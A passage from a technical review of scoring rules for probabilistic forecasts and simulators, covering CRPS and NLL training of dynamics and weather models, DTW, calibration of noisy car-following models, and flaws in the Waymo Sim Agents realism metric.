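One-step CRPS and NLL agree on the best model and on the worst. The model they rank worst is the best on the 100-step measures. The rankings therefore differ more between horizons than between scoring rules. The best one-step model has roughly six to ten times the final error of the free-running models, and choosing CRPS over NLL for one-step evaluation would not have revealed this.

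The last model's very poor one-step NLL still points to a real fault. Its median squared error at one step is 0.010, the same as that of the model trained on free-running NLL, but its NLL is worse by more than seven. The two models' central predictions are about equally good, so the difference must come mainly from the predicted spread. The last model's spread is probably too small, which is the error NLL penalises most.

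A likely cause is an approximation in the training objective. The exact distribution after h free-running steps is difficult to compute, so Brunzema and colleagues treat it as normal, with h times the one-step variance. In the running example, that would give a variance of 7.6 after 40 steps, while the true value is 1. A model trained this way could improve its score by understating its one-step noise. The free-running NLL objective uses the same approximation, but it penalizes large errors late in the rollout more heavily, which pushes the noise estimate back up. Brunzema and colleagues justify the approximation for short time steps, over which a system barely changes. They also report that the CRPS-trained model's coverage tends to be worse than the mixture model's on several simulated systems.

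Those simulations show why the choice of training score matters. In one, a point circles a ring, moving slowly on some arcs and fast on others. Because the recordings have a fixed time step, about 82% of the samples come from the slow arcs. Models make larger errors on the fast arcs. Under NLL, the best constant variance equals the mean squared error, so a few large errors inflate the noise estimate everywhere. Models trained on teacher-forced or free-running CRPS recovered a noise level close to the true one.

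CRPS also made free-running training stable. The slope of the score with respect to the forecast mean determines how far a training step moves the model. For a normal forecast whose mean is too low by z standard deviations, the slope's magnitude is z/σ under NLL and 2Φ(z) − 1 under CRPS. With σ = 0.1 and an error of 5, these are 500 and 1. Free-running training passes these slopes back through every earlier step, which can amplify them. It broke down with NLL on all the chaotic systems in the benchmark but ran without failure with CRPS. Both scores are proper, so propriety does not explain the difference.

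### Training on CRPS or on a generative objective

Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, compared training with CRPS to flow matching, the usual way to train a flow model. They trained networks of about 80 million parameters for 94 GPU-hours each to imitate simulations of four physical systems on a 64 × 64 grid, predicting four time steps at once. The CRPS-trained network makes an ensemble by running several times with different random noise. The flow model works on a compressed version of the grid.

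The table gives results for a single prediction of four steps. Coverage error is the average gap between the stated and the actual coverage of the prediction intervals.

| System | CRPS × 1,000, CRPS-trained | CRPS × 1,000, flow | Coverage error, CRPS-trained | Coverage error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 0.088 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Rising smoke | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chemical patterns | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
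| Superfluid | 9.7 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Coverage is more informative than CRPS here, since a model trained on CRPS should score well on it, and the two measures don't always agree. On the swirling fluid, the flow model has worse CRPS but better coverage than the CRPS-trained model. When Greenbury and colleagues retrained both models on the superfluid with a different random seed, the flow model had the better CRPS (9.6 against 11) but still had the larger coverage error (0.23 against 0.04).

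Both models then ran freely for 100 steps. Coverage usually worsened with time for both, and the CRPS-trained ensembles had a more consistent advantage than in the single predictions. Accuracy was broadly similar, except on the swirling fluid, where the CRPS-trained model's error was 10 to 100 times lower.

Much of the gap in the table comes from compressing the data, so these results don't show that flow matching is a worse objective. When Greenbury and colleagues trained the flow model on the original grid, its coverage was about as good as the CRPS-trained model's. Compressing the smoke data 24-fold instead of 6-fold made the flow model's coverage and accuracy worse. The practical advantage of CRPS is speed. The CRPS-trained model generates each sample in one pass through the network, which takes about 15 milliseconds, while the flow model needs 50 steps and about 650 to 715 milliseconds.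 This makes CRPS much more practical for working on the original grid.

Training on a proper score did not guarantee calibration either. In some runs, interval coverage got worse while validation CRPS kept improving, apparently because the ensembles were narrowing towards a single prediction. Greenbury and colleagues therefore used an interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises outcomes outside them, to choose which version of the network to keep.

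*Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators* (Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) made existing networks that predict a single outcome probabilistic by adding a noise input and continuing to train them on CRPS. CRPS equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread, so the new objective starts close to the old one. Retraining on CRPS lowered CRPS over rollouts by 20–54% compared with the same amount of extra training on the old objective. Part of that gain is expected, because CRPS rewards forecasts that represent uncertainty and a single prediction can't. But the root-mean-square error, which doesn't reward spread directly, also fell by up to 30%.

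### Why training on marginals can give coherent fields

These studies train networks on CRPS computed separately at each grid point. A forecast that produces smooth weather maps therefore gets the same score as one that has the same distribution at each grid point but draws the values independently. Even so, the trained networks' forecasts usually look coherent.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, with GenCast, a diffusion model. FGN was trained on per-location CRPS with two samples per forecast, while GenCast's training targets the joint distribution of the next weather state. FGN had better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its CRPS was also 8.7% better for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima, both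 of which depend on how values at different places vary together. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were about as accurate at three days as GenCast's were at two.

FGN predicts six hours ahead and uses its own output as the input for the next prediction, so each sampled state affects all later ones. If the one-step distributions are right, the dependence between steps is right too, by the chain rule set out earlier. The dependence between locations within a single prediction is harder to explain, because per-location CRPS does not determine it.

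Alet and colleagues suggest that this dependence comes from the way noise enters the network. All the randomness in a prediction of 87 million numbers comes from the same 32 random numbers, which affect the calculation at every location in the same way. A simplified linear model shows how this could work. Suppose the forecast at location i is its mean plus a weighted sum of these normal random numbers, with weight vector wᵢ. Then the variance at location i is the squared length of wᵢ, and the correlation between locations i and j is the cosine of the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ.

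Per-location CRPS depends on the lengths of these vectors but not on the angles between them. Reversing the vector at every other grid point would make neighbouring places vary in opposite directions without changing the score. This is unlikely to happen because the network uses the same parameters at every location, so neighbouring places with similar weather tend to get similar vectors. Two locations whose vectors are 26 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.9. If each location had its own independent noise, the correlations between locations would all be zero, but the CRPS could be just as good.

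Alet and colleagues present this as speculation and note that it guarantees nothing. A smaller version of FGN, trained without rollouts and using one network instead of four, still beat GenCast on almost all measures, which is some evidence for the idea. Shared noise can also impose too much structure. In the linear model, 32 noise numbers can't produce independent variation at more than 32 locations. FGN's forecasts sometimes contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, which Alet and colleagues suspect may be caused by too few noise numbers.

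FGN and GenCast also have different marginals, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dependence. Since FGN is 6.5% better at single locations, it would probably be somewhat better on regional averages even if its spatial dependence were no better than GenCast's. Shuffling each model's ensemble members separately at every location, as Xu did at every time step, would show how much the learned dependence contributes.

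Greenbury and colleagues' emulators are an easier case in principle. The simulations they emulate are deterministic, so the starting state and settings almost always determine the entire future, and the correct forecast puts all its probability on one value at each point. Only one joint distribution has these marginals, so per-location CRPS is enough to identify it. Dependence still matters in practice, because an imperfect emulator is uncertain about the outcome and its errors at neighbouring points are related.

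### Dynamic time warping in use

Researchers first used DTW to train neural forecasters in order to reduce blurring in their predictions. Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, introduced the loss described earlier, which combines smoothed DTW with the temporal distortion index. They trained two kinds of network on artificial step changes, heartbeat recordings and hourly road traffic. Networks trained on the combined loss did better on DTW and timing than those trained on squared error, and remained competitive on squared error.

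Le Guen and Thome also trained networks on smoothed DTW alone. They weighted the two parts of their own loss so that training on it would give a comparable DTW on validation data. Any similarity in DTW is therefore partly a result of tuning, and the useful comparison is on squared error and timing.

Their artificial data show what a low DTW establishes. Each series jumps to a new level at a time that the earlier values predict only to within about three steps. Suppose the jump has height 1 and the seven possible times are equally likely. The table gives the expected total error of four forecasts, using squared differences for DTW.

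| Forecast | Squared error | DTW | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual ramp (the average path) | 1.14 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| Sharp jump at the middle time | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Sharp jump at the latest time | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Equal chance of all seven jumps | – | – | 1.14 |

Squared error favours the ramp, a path that never occurs. DTW corrects this, but it can't distinguish a jump at the best time from one that is three steps too late on average. A DTW of 0 means only that the forecast has one sharp jump of the right height. CRPS also ranks the sharp jump in the middle above the ramp, and it ranks the honest distribution above both. Every sample path from that distribution is a sharp jump, so a user who wants realistic shapes can get them while using a proper score.

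In 2020 Le Guen and Thome extended the approach to probabilistic forecasts with STRIPE, a model that generates a set of paths with different shapes and timing. On real data they emphasised the quality of the best path in the set. That kind of measure rewards a wide range of paths and does not test whether their frequencies are right.

DTW has also been useful as a diagnostic. In the 2020 study of the geomagnetic index Dst, a trained recurrent network forecast the index one to six hours ahead. Its correlation and root-mean-square error were comparable to those of published models, but on a plot the forecasts looked like the observations shifted to the right. The time shifts along the warping path confirmed this, since they resembled those of a forecast that repeats the latest value. The DTW distance alone would have been misleading, because repeating the latest value gives a very low distance.

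Recent papers more often report DTW alongside other metrics. Brunzema and colleagues compute it on the average of the model's rollouts, separately for each of the robot's state variables, and sum the results. In the table above, DTW ranks the six objectives in the same order as the final error. The low DTW of the free-running models confirms that their average path stays close to the recording, but it adds nothing to the ranking. Because averaging removes the spread of the rollouts, DTW could not have revealed the overconfidence that shows up in the one-step NLL.

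Viswanath and colleagues report DTW alongside squared and absolute error, which is more informative than reporting any of the three alone. If DTW is low and the pointwise errors are high, the forecast probably has the right waveform at the wrong time. If all three are low, the forecast is accurate, but the pointwise errors alone would show that. None of the three measures whether the model's uncertainty is right, because each compares a single path with the recording.

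## Driving simulators scored against recorded human driving

Developers test traffic policies and self-driving cars in simulators, and a simulator whose drivers behave too predictably misses the rare close calls that matter most. Researchers check simulators by comparing their drives with recordings of people, usually with only one recording of each situation. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for models of one car following another, with a single parameter controlling the randomness. The self-driving company Waymo runs a public benchmark for much larger simulators of whole traffic scenes.

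### Car-following models with random noise

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the rate Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v₀ is the speed the driver wants, T the preferred time gap, s₀ the gap at standstill, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. The same inputs always give the same acceleration, so the model needs a source of randomness. Zhou and colleagues studied two versions. QIDM adds an independent random error of strength Q to the acceleration at every time step. When Q is 0.47, the noise alone changes the speed by about 0.7 metres per second over one second. 2D-IDM draws the preferred time gap at random between T_min and T_min + ΔT.

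Calibration means choosing the parameters that give the best score on recorded drives. The recorded quantity is the spacing between the two cars.

### What the three common objectives reward

Let X be a simulated path and Y an independent real one. Write μ for a mean path and tr Σ for the variances at all the steps added together. If the evaluator averages the squared error over many runs, the expected result is

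E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_sim − μ_real‖² + tr Σ_sim + tr Σ_real.

This follows from subtracting each path's own mean, because X and Y are independent and the cross terms then average to zero. The middle term, the simulator's spread, causes the loss of randomness described in the first section. Using the unsquared distance has the same problem. For a normal forecast with the right mean, the average distance is proportional to √(σ_sim² + σ_real²), which is also smallest at σ_sim = 0. That average distance is the energy score without its spread term.

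If the evaluator instead averages N runs into one path and then computes its squared error, the expected result is

‖μ_sim − μ_real‖² + tr Σ_sim/N + tr Σ_real.

With many runs, the middle term vanishes, and noise in the data determines the estimate of any parameter that changes only the spread. With few runs, the middle term still pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

This objective can also misestimate a parameter that changes both the mean and the spread. In 2D-IDM, the average time gap is T_min + ΔT/2. Zhou and colleagues generated data with T_min = 0.6 and ΔT = 0.73, then fitted ΔT with T_min fixed at the wrong value of 0.7. Keeping the average right requires ΔT = 0.53. The median estimate over 50 calibrations was 0.546, so the fit used ΔT to correct the mean, although ΔT also sets the spread.

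The third objective, the error of the closest run, is lowest at a spread that depends on the number of runs. For a single normal value with a true standard deviation of 1, Zhou and colleagues found that the best simulated standard deviation was 0.55 with two runs, 0.95 with five and 1.275 with twenty. This optimum approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of runs grows.

Long paths have the opposite effect. If a path has 1,200 independent steps, lucky and unlucky steps average out, so all runs are almost equally far from the recording. Even the closest of many runs then has nearly the full error from its own randomness, so small spreads score best. A rough calculation puts the best spread at about 4% of the true one with ten runs and 10% with 2,000. The best spread in the paper's numerical solution also more than doubles over that range. Real drives fall somewhere between these cases because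 neighbouring steps are strongly correlated.

### Recovering a known noise level

To test the objectives, Zhou and colleagues generated QIDM drives with Q = 0.47 and estimated Q from each one. They held the other parameters at their true values and added no measurement error. They computed 50 estimates with each method, using 500 runs per evaluation for the simulation-based ones.

| Method | Median estimate of Q | Interquartile range |
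|---|---|---|
| Exact one-step likelihood | 0.468 | 0.025 |
| Average error over runs | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Error of the average run | 0.275 | 0.486 |
| Error of the closest run | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| Energy score | 0.382 | 0.221 |

Exact likelihood is teacher-forced. At each step it compares the real acceleration with the one IDM computes from the real situation. The average squared error, multiplied by the step length, estimates Q. A path of 1,200 steps provides 1,200 independent errors, so by a standard formula the interquartile range of the estimates should be about 0.026, close to the 0.025 in the table. The energy score reduces the whole path to a single number, so it provides much less information about Q.

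The energy score's median is also too low, but mostly because there was only one observed drive. With 2, 4, 8 and 12 drives, the medians were 0.453, 0.467, 0.432 and 0.453. Increasing the number of simulated runs from 20 to 2,000 had little effect on the energy score's estimate, which rose from 0.356 to 0.369, while the closest-run estimate rose from 0.129 to 0.238.

Some of the same researchers had recommended the closest-run objective in 2025, after it recovered planted parameters almost exactly. That study used a fixed number of runs and searched a grid that contained the true values, two advantages that the new test removed.

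However, the energy score was not always the most accurate objective in a harder test, where Zhou and colleagues estimated all six parameters at once from data with measurement error, using two different drives by the car ahead. For QIDM, the energy score's average error in the noise parameter was 44% on one drive and 65% on the other, the lowest of the four objectives. For 2D-IDM, its average error was 76% and 67%, compared with 35% and 48% when the objective was the error of the average run, which benefits because ΔT also moves the mean. Each figure averages only ten calibrations, and on a sample that small an improper objective can come closer to the true value than a proper one.

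The energy score is also slower to compute because it compares every pair of runs. With 2,000 runs, one evaluation took 824 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for the closest-run error.

### Eleven drivers and 109 held-out runs

For real data, Zhou and colleagues used recordings of 11 people following an automated car that repeated the same speed programme up to 12 times. Such repetition is rare in driving data, and it shows how much one person's driving varies in the same situation. The researchers tested on each of the 109 runs in turn, calibrating QIDM separately with each objective.

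| Objective used to calibrate | Coverage of 90% band | PIT distance from uniform | Simulated spread ÷ real spread | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over runs | 0.1% | 0.762 | 0.000 | 71.67 | 799.68 |
| Error of the average run | 1.7% | 0.751 | 0.019 | 71.15 | 788.94 |
| Error of the closest run | 34.4% | 0.541 | 0.557 | 60.69 | 626.99 |
| Energy score | 42.1% | 0.505 | 0.738 | 60.11 | 610.84 |

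Training on the energy score gives the best result in every column. This is unsurprising for the held-out energy score, but none of the objectives optimised the other four measures. The two objectives that don't reward spread produce almost deterministic simulators. The energy score's advantage over the closest competing objective is much smaller, about 1% in energy score and 3% in variogram score.

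The best simulator's 90% band contains the real spacing only 42.1% of the time. Too little spread explains only part of this. If the simulated distribution were normal, correctly centred and 0.738 times as wide as the real one, its band would contain about 78% of outcomes. For coverage to fall to 42%, the centre would also have to be off by about 1.4 standard deviations.

Under a proper score, a forecast with a fixed centre error of that size should become wider. For a single normal value, the expected CRPS would be lowest with a spread 1.9 times the true one. The fitted spread is instead below the true one, which suggests that the centre error varies along the drive. A single noise parameter widens the band everywhere, including where the model already follows the driver well. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the low coverage to a mismatch in the deterministic part of the model that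 adding noise cannot repair.

### The wrong kind of noise

The model also has too little memory. Drivers who are further back than usual tend to stay back for a while. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a run's deviation from the driver's average path correlates with its deviation five seconds later. In the data the correlation is 0.569. QIDM gives 0.219, 2D-IDM gives 0.152, and a reference model with persistent acceleration noise gives 0.641. (The paper describes the deviations as accelerations in one place and spacings in another. Independent acceleration noise has no correlation after five seconds, so the figures probably refer to spacing.)

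In the reference model, each acceleration error carries over 92% of the error 0.1 seconds earlier. Over long drives, these persistent errors add up, while independent errors tend to cancel. If both have the same variance at each step, the persistent errors eventually produce 24 times as much variance in speed, or almost five times the standard deviation, before the driver's corrections reduce it. A QIDM simulator fitted to such a driver by one-step likelihood would get the size of each acceleration error right but still drive far too regularly. Exact likelihood is the most efficient method when the model is correct, as in the recovery test, but here it would fit a model that cannot produce the right paths at any value of Q.

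The energy and variogram scores did not reveal this problem. They ranked the objectives in the same order, and their values had a rank correlation of 0.71 across drivers and methods. All the simulators they compared had the same structure and too little memory. A proper score identifies the best compromise among the candidates, but an evaluator needs other checks, such as the correlation of the deviations, to see whether any candidate is adequate.

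Other researchers have tried to improve the noise model. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023) replaced the independent errors in IDM with an autoregressive process and concluded that models should use the driver's actions over the past ten seconds. In *When Context Is Not Enough*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) let a neural network vary the size and persistence of the noise with the driving situation. On German motorway recordings, this gave better-calibrated uncertainty than noise with fixed persistence.

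Calibrating on repeated runs also helps. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the simulator to all of a driver's training runs instead of one, the distance between simulated and held-out runs fell for QIDM (p = 0.041). It also fell for 2D-IDM, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.226). About three quarters of the residual variance came from stable differences between drivers, so a simulator fitted to pooled drivers could reproduce those differences as randomness within each driver. All the data come from one site and one speed programme.

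### How the Waymo challenge turns 32 rollouts into one score

Simulators that model traffic scenes with many road users are usually neural networks whose probability density for a whole scene cannot be computed. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out a benchmark for such simulators. Each simulator receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It must then generate 32 continuations of the scene, each lasting 8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The rules require free-running simulation, in which every road user reacts to the simulated scene at each step. Each scene has one recorded continuation.

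The organisers compute nine features for each road user. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe its relation to other objects: distance to the nearest object, time to collision with the vehicle ahead, and whether it collides. The last two are its distance to the road edge and whether it leaves the road.

The appendix of *SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), also from Waymo, gives the formula. For each feature, such as speed, the program pools one road user's values from all 80 steps of all 32 rollouts and sorts these 2,560 values into bins. The share of values in each bin is the forecast probability. At every recorded step, the program computes a binned NLL, which is minus the logarithm of the share in the bin that contains the real value. It averages the NLL over the steps and takes the exponential of minus the average,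 which gives a result between 0 and 1, where higher is better. It then averages the results over road users and scenes, and a weighted average of the nine features gives the realism score. In 2023, collisions and road departures each had twice the weight of any other feature, so together they made up about 36% of the score.

Montali and colleagues score separate features because a full traffic scene has too many dimensions to estimate its likelihood directly, and because separate scores show entrants what kind of error they are making. They use histograms because some simulators can produce samples but not probabilities, and histograms treat all entries alike. They rejected the collision rate as a sole measure because a simulator in which nobody moves has no collisions, and they rejected the average distance from the recorded path because a driver usually has several realistic options.

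### What pooling and binning leave out

Pooling the steps removes the order of events. Suppose a real car stands still for four seconds and then drives at 10 metres per second for four. A simulator that reproduces this exactly in all 32 rollouts puts half its values in each of two speed bins, so it scores 0.5 on speed. A simulator that drives first and then stops also scores 0.5, as does one in which half the rollouts stand still throughout and the other half drive throughout. The acceleration and distance features would separate some of these cases.

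Montali and colleagues deliberately pooled values across time steps so that a simulator need not brake in exactly the same tenth of a second as the real driver. Pooling also makes the histograms usable, since 32 values per step would leave most bins empty. As a result, even 32 copies of the recording score well below 1. In the 2023 version they scored 0.722 overall, which the organisers treat as a practical upper limit.

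A simulator with exactly the right probabilities would score below that limit, because copying the recording requires knowing the future. Nobody knows how far below, so part of the gap between the best entries and the copied recording may come from uncertainty that no simulator could remove.

Binning has the drawbacks described earlier for NLL from samples, since a near miss scores no better than a distant one and empty bins need smoothing. The program adds 0.1 to the count in every bin. With 2,560 values, an empty bin then has a probability of about 0.00004 and an NLL of about 10. If the recorded value falls in an empty bin at one step out of 80, that step multiplies the feature's score by about 0.88.

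The score also treats the features separately, so a simulator could have the right mixes of speeds and gaps but combine high speeds with short gaps too often. Only time to collision would be likely to reveal this error. Applying CRPS or the energy score to the same features would avoid the bins, and using the short time windows suggested earlier for peaks would keep some information about order.

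### Why fewer collisions than reality can score better

The step that turns each NLL back into a probability has a more serious effect, because it can make the score improper. Collision is a single yes-or-no outcome for each road user's whole path. If a share p of the rollouts contains a collision, the formula gives the simulator p when the real road user collided and 1 − p when it did not. If collisions really happen with probability q, the expected score is

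qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

This is linear in p, so for any q below one half the best choice is p = 0. Exponentiating before averaging over road users cancels the logarithm that would have made the score proper.

Jiang and colleagues report a collision rate of 2.8% and an off-road rate of 11.1% in the recordings. If every road user has the same risk and there is no smoothing, a simulator with the true collision rate has an expected collision score of 0.946, while one that never collides scores 0.972. The corresponding off-road scores are 0.803 and 0.889. With the 2023 weights, a simulator that never collides or leaves the road gains about 0.02 in total over one with the true rates, which is more than the 0.009 between the best two entries that year. Averaging the logarithms over all road users in a scene before exponentiating would reduce this gain but not remove it.

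Other features have the same problem when they barely change during a path. If a car waits at a junction for the whole 8 seconds with probability 0.7 and drives through otherwise, the correct simulator scores about 0.58 on a two-bin speed feature, while a simulator in which the car always waits scores 0.7. When a feature varies from step to step, the average of the logarithms includes many different values, and the heavy penalty for empty bins favours varied rollouts. This may be why Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied rollouts from one model scored 11% higher than 32 copies of its most likely rollout.

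Several 2023 entrants deliberately removed collisions from their simulations, for instance by discarding any rollout that contained one. Montali and colleagues worried that this excludes rare events that happen in real driving, where some drivers are distracted, and suggested adding more collisions to the data. That would not change the incentive to remove them as long as collisions remain less likely than not.

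### The closest rollout

The benchmark also reports two distances that don't enter the realism score. Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between simulated and recorded positions over all steps and rollouts. minADE uses only the rollout with the smallest average distance. These are the first and third car-following objectives, with distances instead of squared distances. The table gives some of the 2023 results. Wayformer, MTR+++ and MVTE are neural simulators, and MVTE won the challenge.

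| Entry | Realism score | ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, 32 identical rollouts | 0.575 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.86 | 1.67 |

MVTE, the winner, has the worst ADE of the three, behind a simulator with no randomness. The same bias drove the noise in the car-following model to zero. MVTE narrowly has the best minADE, the error of the closest rollout. Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE tended to have higher realism scores, but found no such trend for ADE.

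Fixing the number of rollouts at 32 makes minADE comparable between entries, but, as in the car-following case, the spread that scores best with 32 rollouts may be wider or narrower than the true one. Like best-of-N DTW, minADE also ignores every rollout except the closest one.

The measure is better suited to a simulator that is supposed to follow instructions, because closeness to one path is then the goal. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) steers existing simulators with sketched paths, driving-behaviour codes or text, and uses minADE to check whether the road users follow them. It derives the sketches and codes from the recorded future, so the accompanying 0.02–0.03 rise in realism doesn't show that the simulator would be more realistic without that information.

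### Changes to the metric and criticism of it

Waymo has revised the calculation several times, so scores from different years are not comparable. In December 2023 it corrected the collision and off-road features, and the original results remain on its *Sim Agents (v0)* page. In March 2024 it adopted smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, according to its *Sim Agents* page. MVTE scores 0.645 in the 2023 paper and 0.732 under the 2024 rules in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, although its ADE and minADE are identical in both. The copied recording's score rose from 0.722 to 0.819. Applying the 2023 weights to its new feature scores would give only about 0.75, so the 2024 version must give more weight to the features on which the recording does best, such as collisions and road departures.

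The last formal edition took place in 2025. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal challenge for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the official protocol as also reporting traffic-light violations. It gives realism scores of 0.763 for SMART and 0.765 for CAT-K, two widely used simulators.

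The score can reward imitation at the expense of safety. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which the recorded vehicle counts as off-road, so simulators that leave the road more often match the recording better and safer ones lose points. Across all scenes, however, the exponential step favors simulators that stay on the road, because most recorded vehicles do.

The simulator with the best realism score isn't necessarily the safest. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Simulators trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves scored 0.68, or 0.725 with extra constraints on their behaviour, but they crashed less and completed more trips. Much of SMART's advantage over the unconstrained version came from its scores for speed, acceleration and distance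 to other objects. These results suggest that developers should report crash rates separately from realism scores. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, uses the challenge as a case study in whether a single number can measure how human a driving policy is.

The recordings are incomplete. A car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors couldn't see, and a simulator trained on that recording can learn to stop for no visible reason. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise such behaviour and guide the simulator away from it, which cut collisions by 31%. The official score covers only selected road users, so they also measured the behaviour of all moving road users.

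The score cannot show whether simulated drivers react to the car under test, which is the main reason for building these simulators. Entrants upload finished paths, and in 2023 the organisers checked the free-running rule by reading each team's report. Jiang and colleagues ran their simulator in two ways. When it planned all 8 seconds at once, so that no simulated driver could respond to anything unexpected, it scored 0.736 on realism with a minADE of 1.10. When it updated every 0.1 seconds, it scored 0.703 with a minADE of 1.77. The version that cannot react did better on both measures, although it is useless for testing a self-driving car and the rules exclude it. To test for reactions, Montali and colleagues propose that future versions run each simulator against a car whose behaviour the entrant doesn't control.
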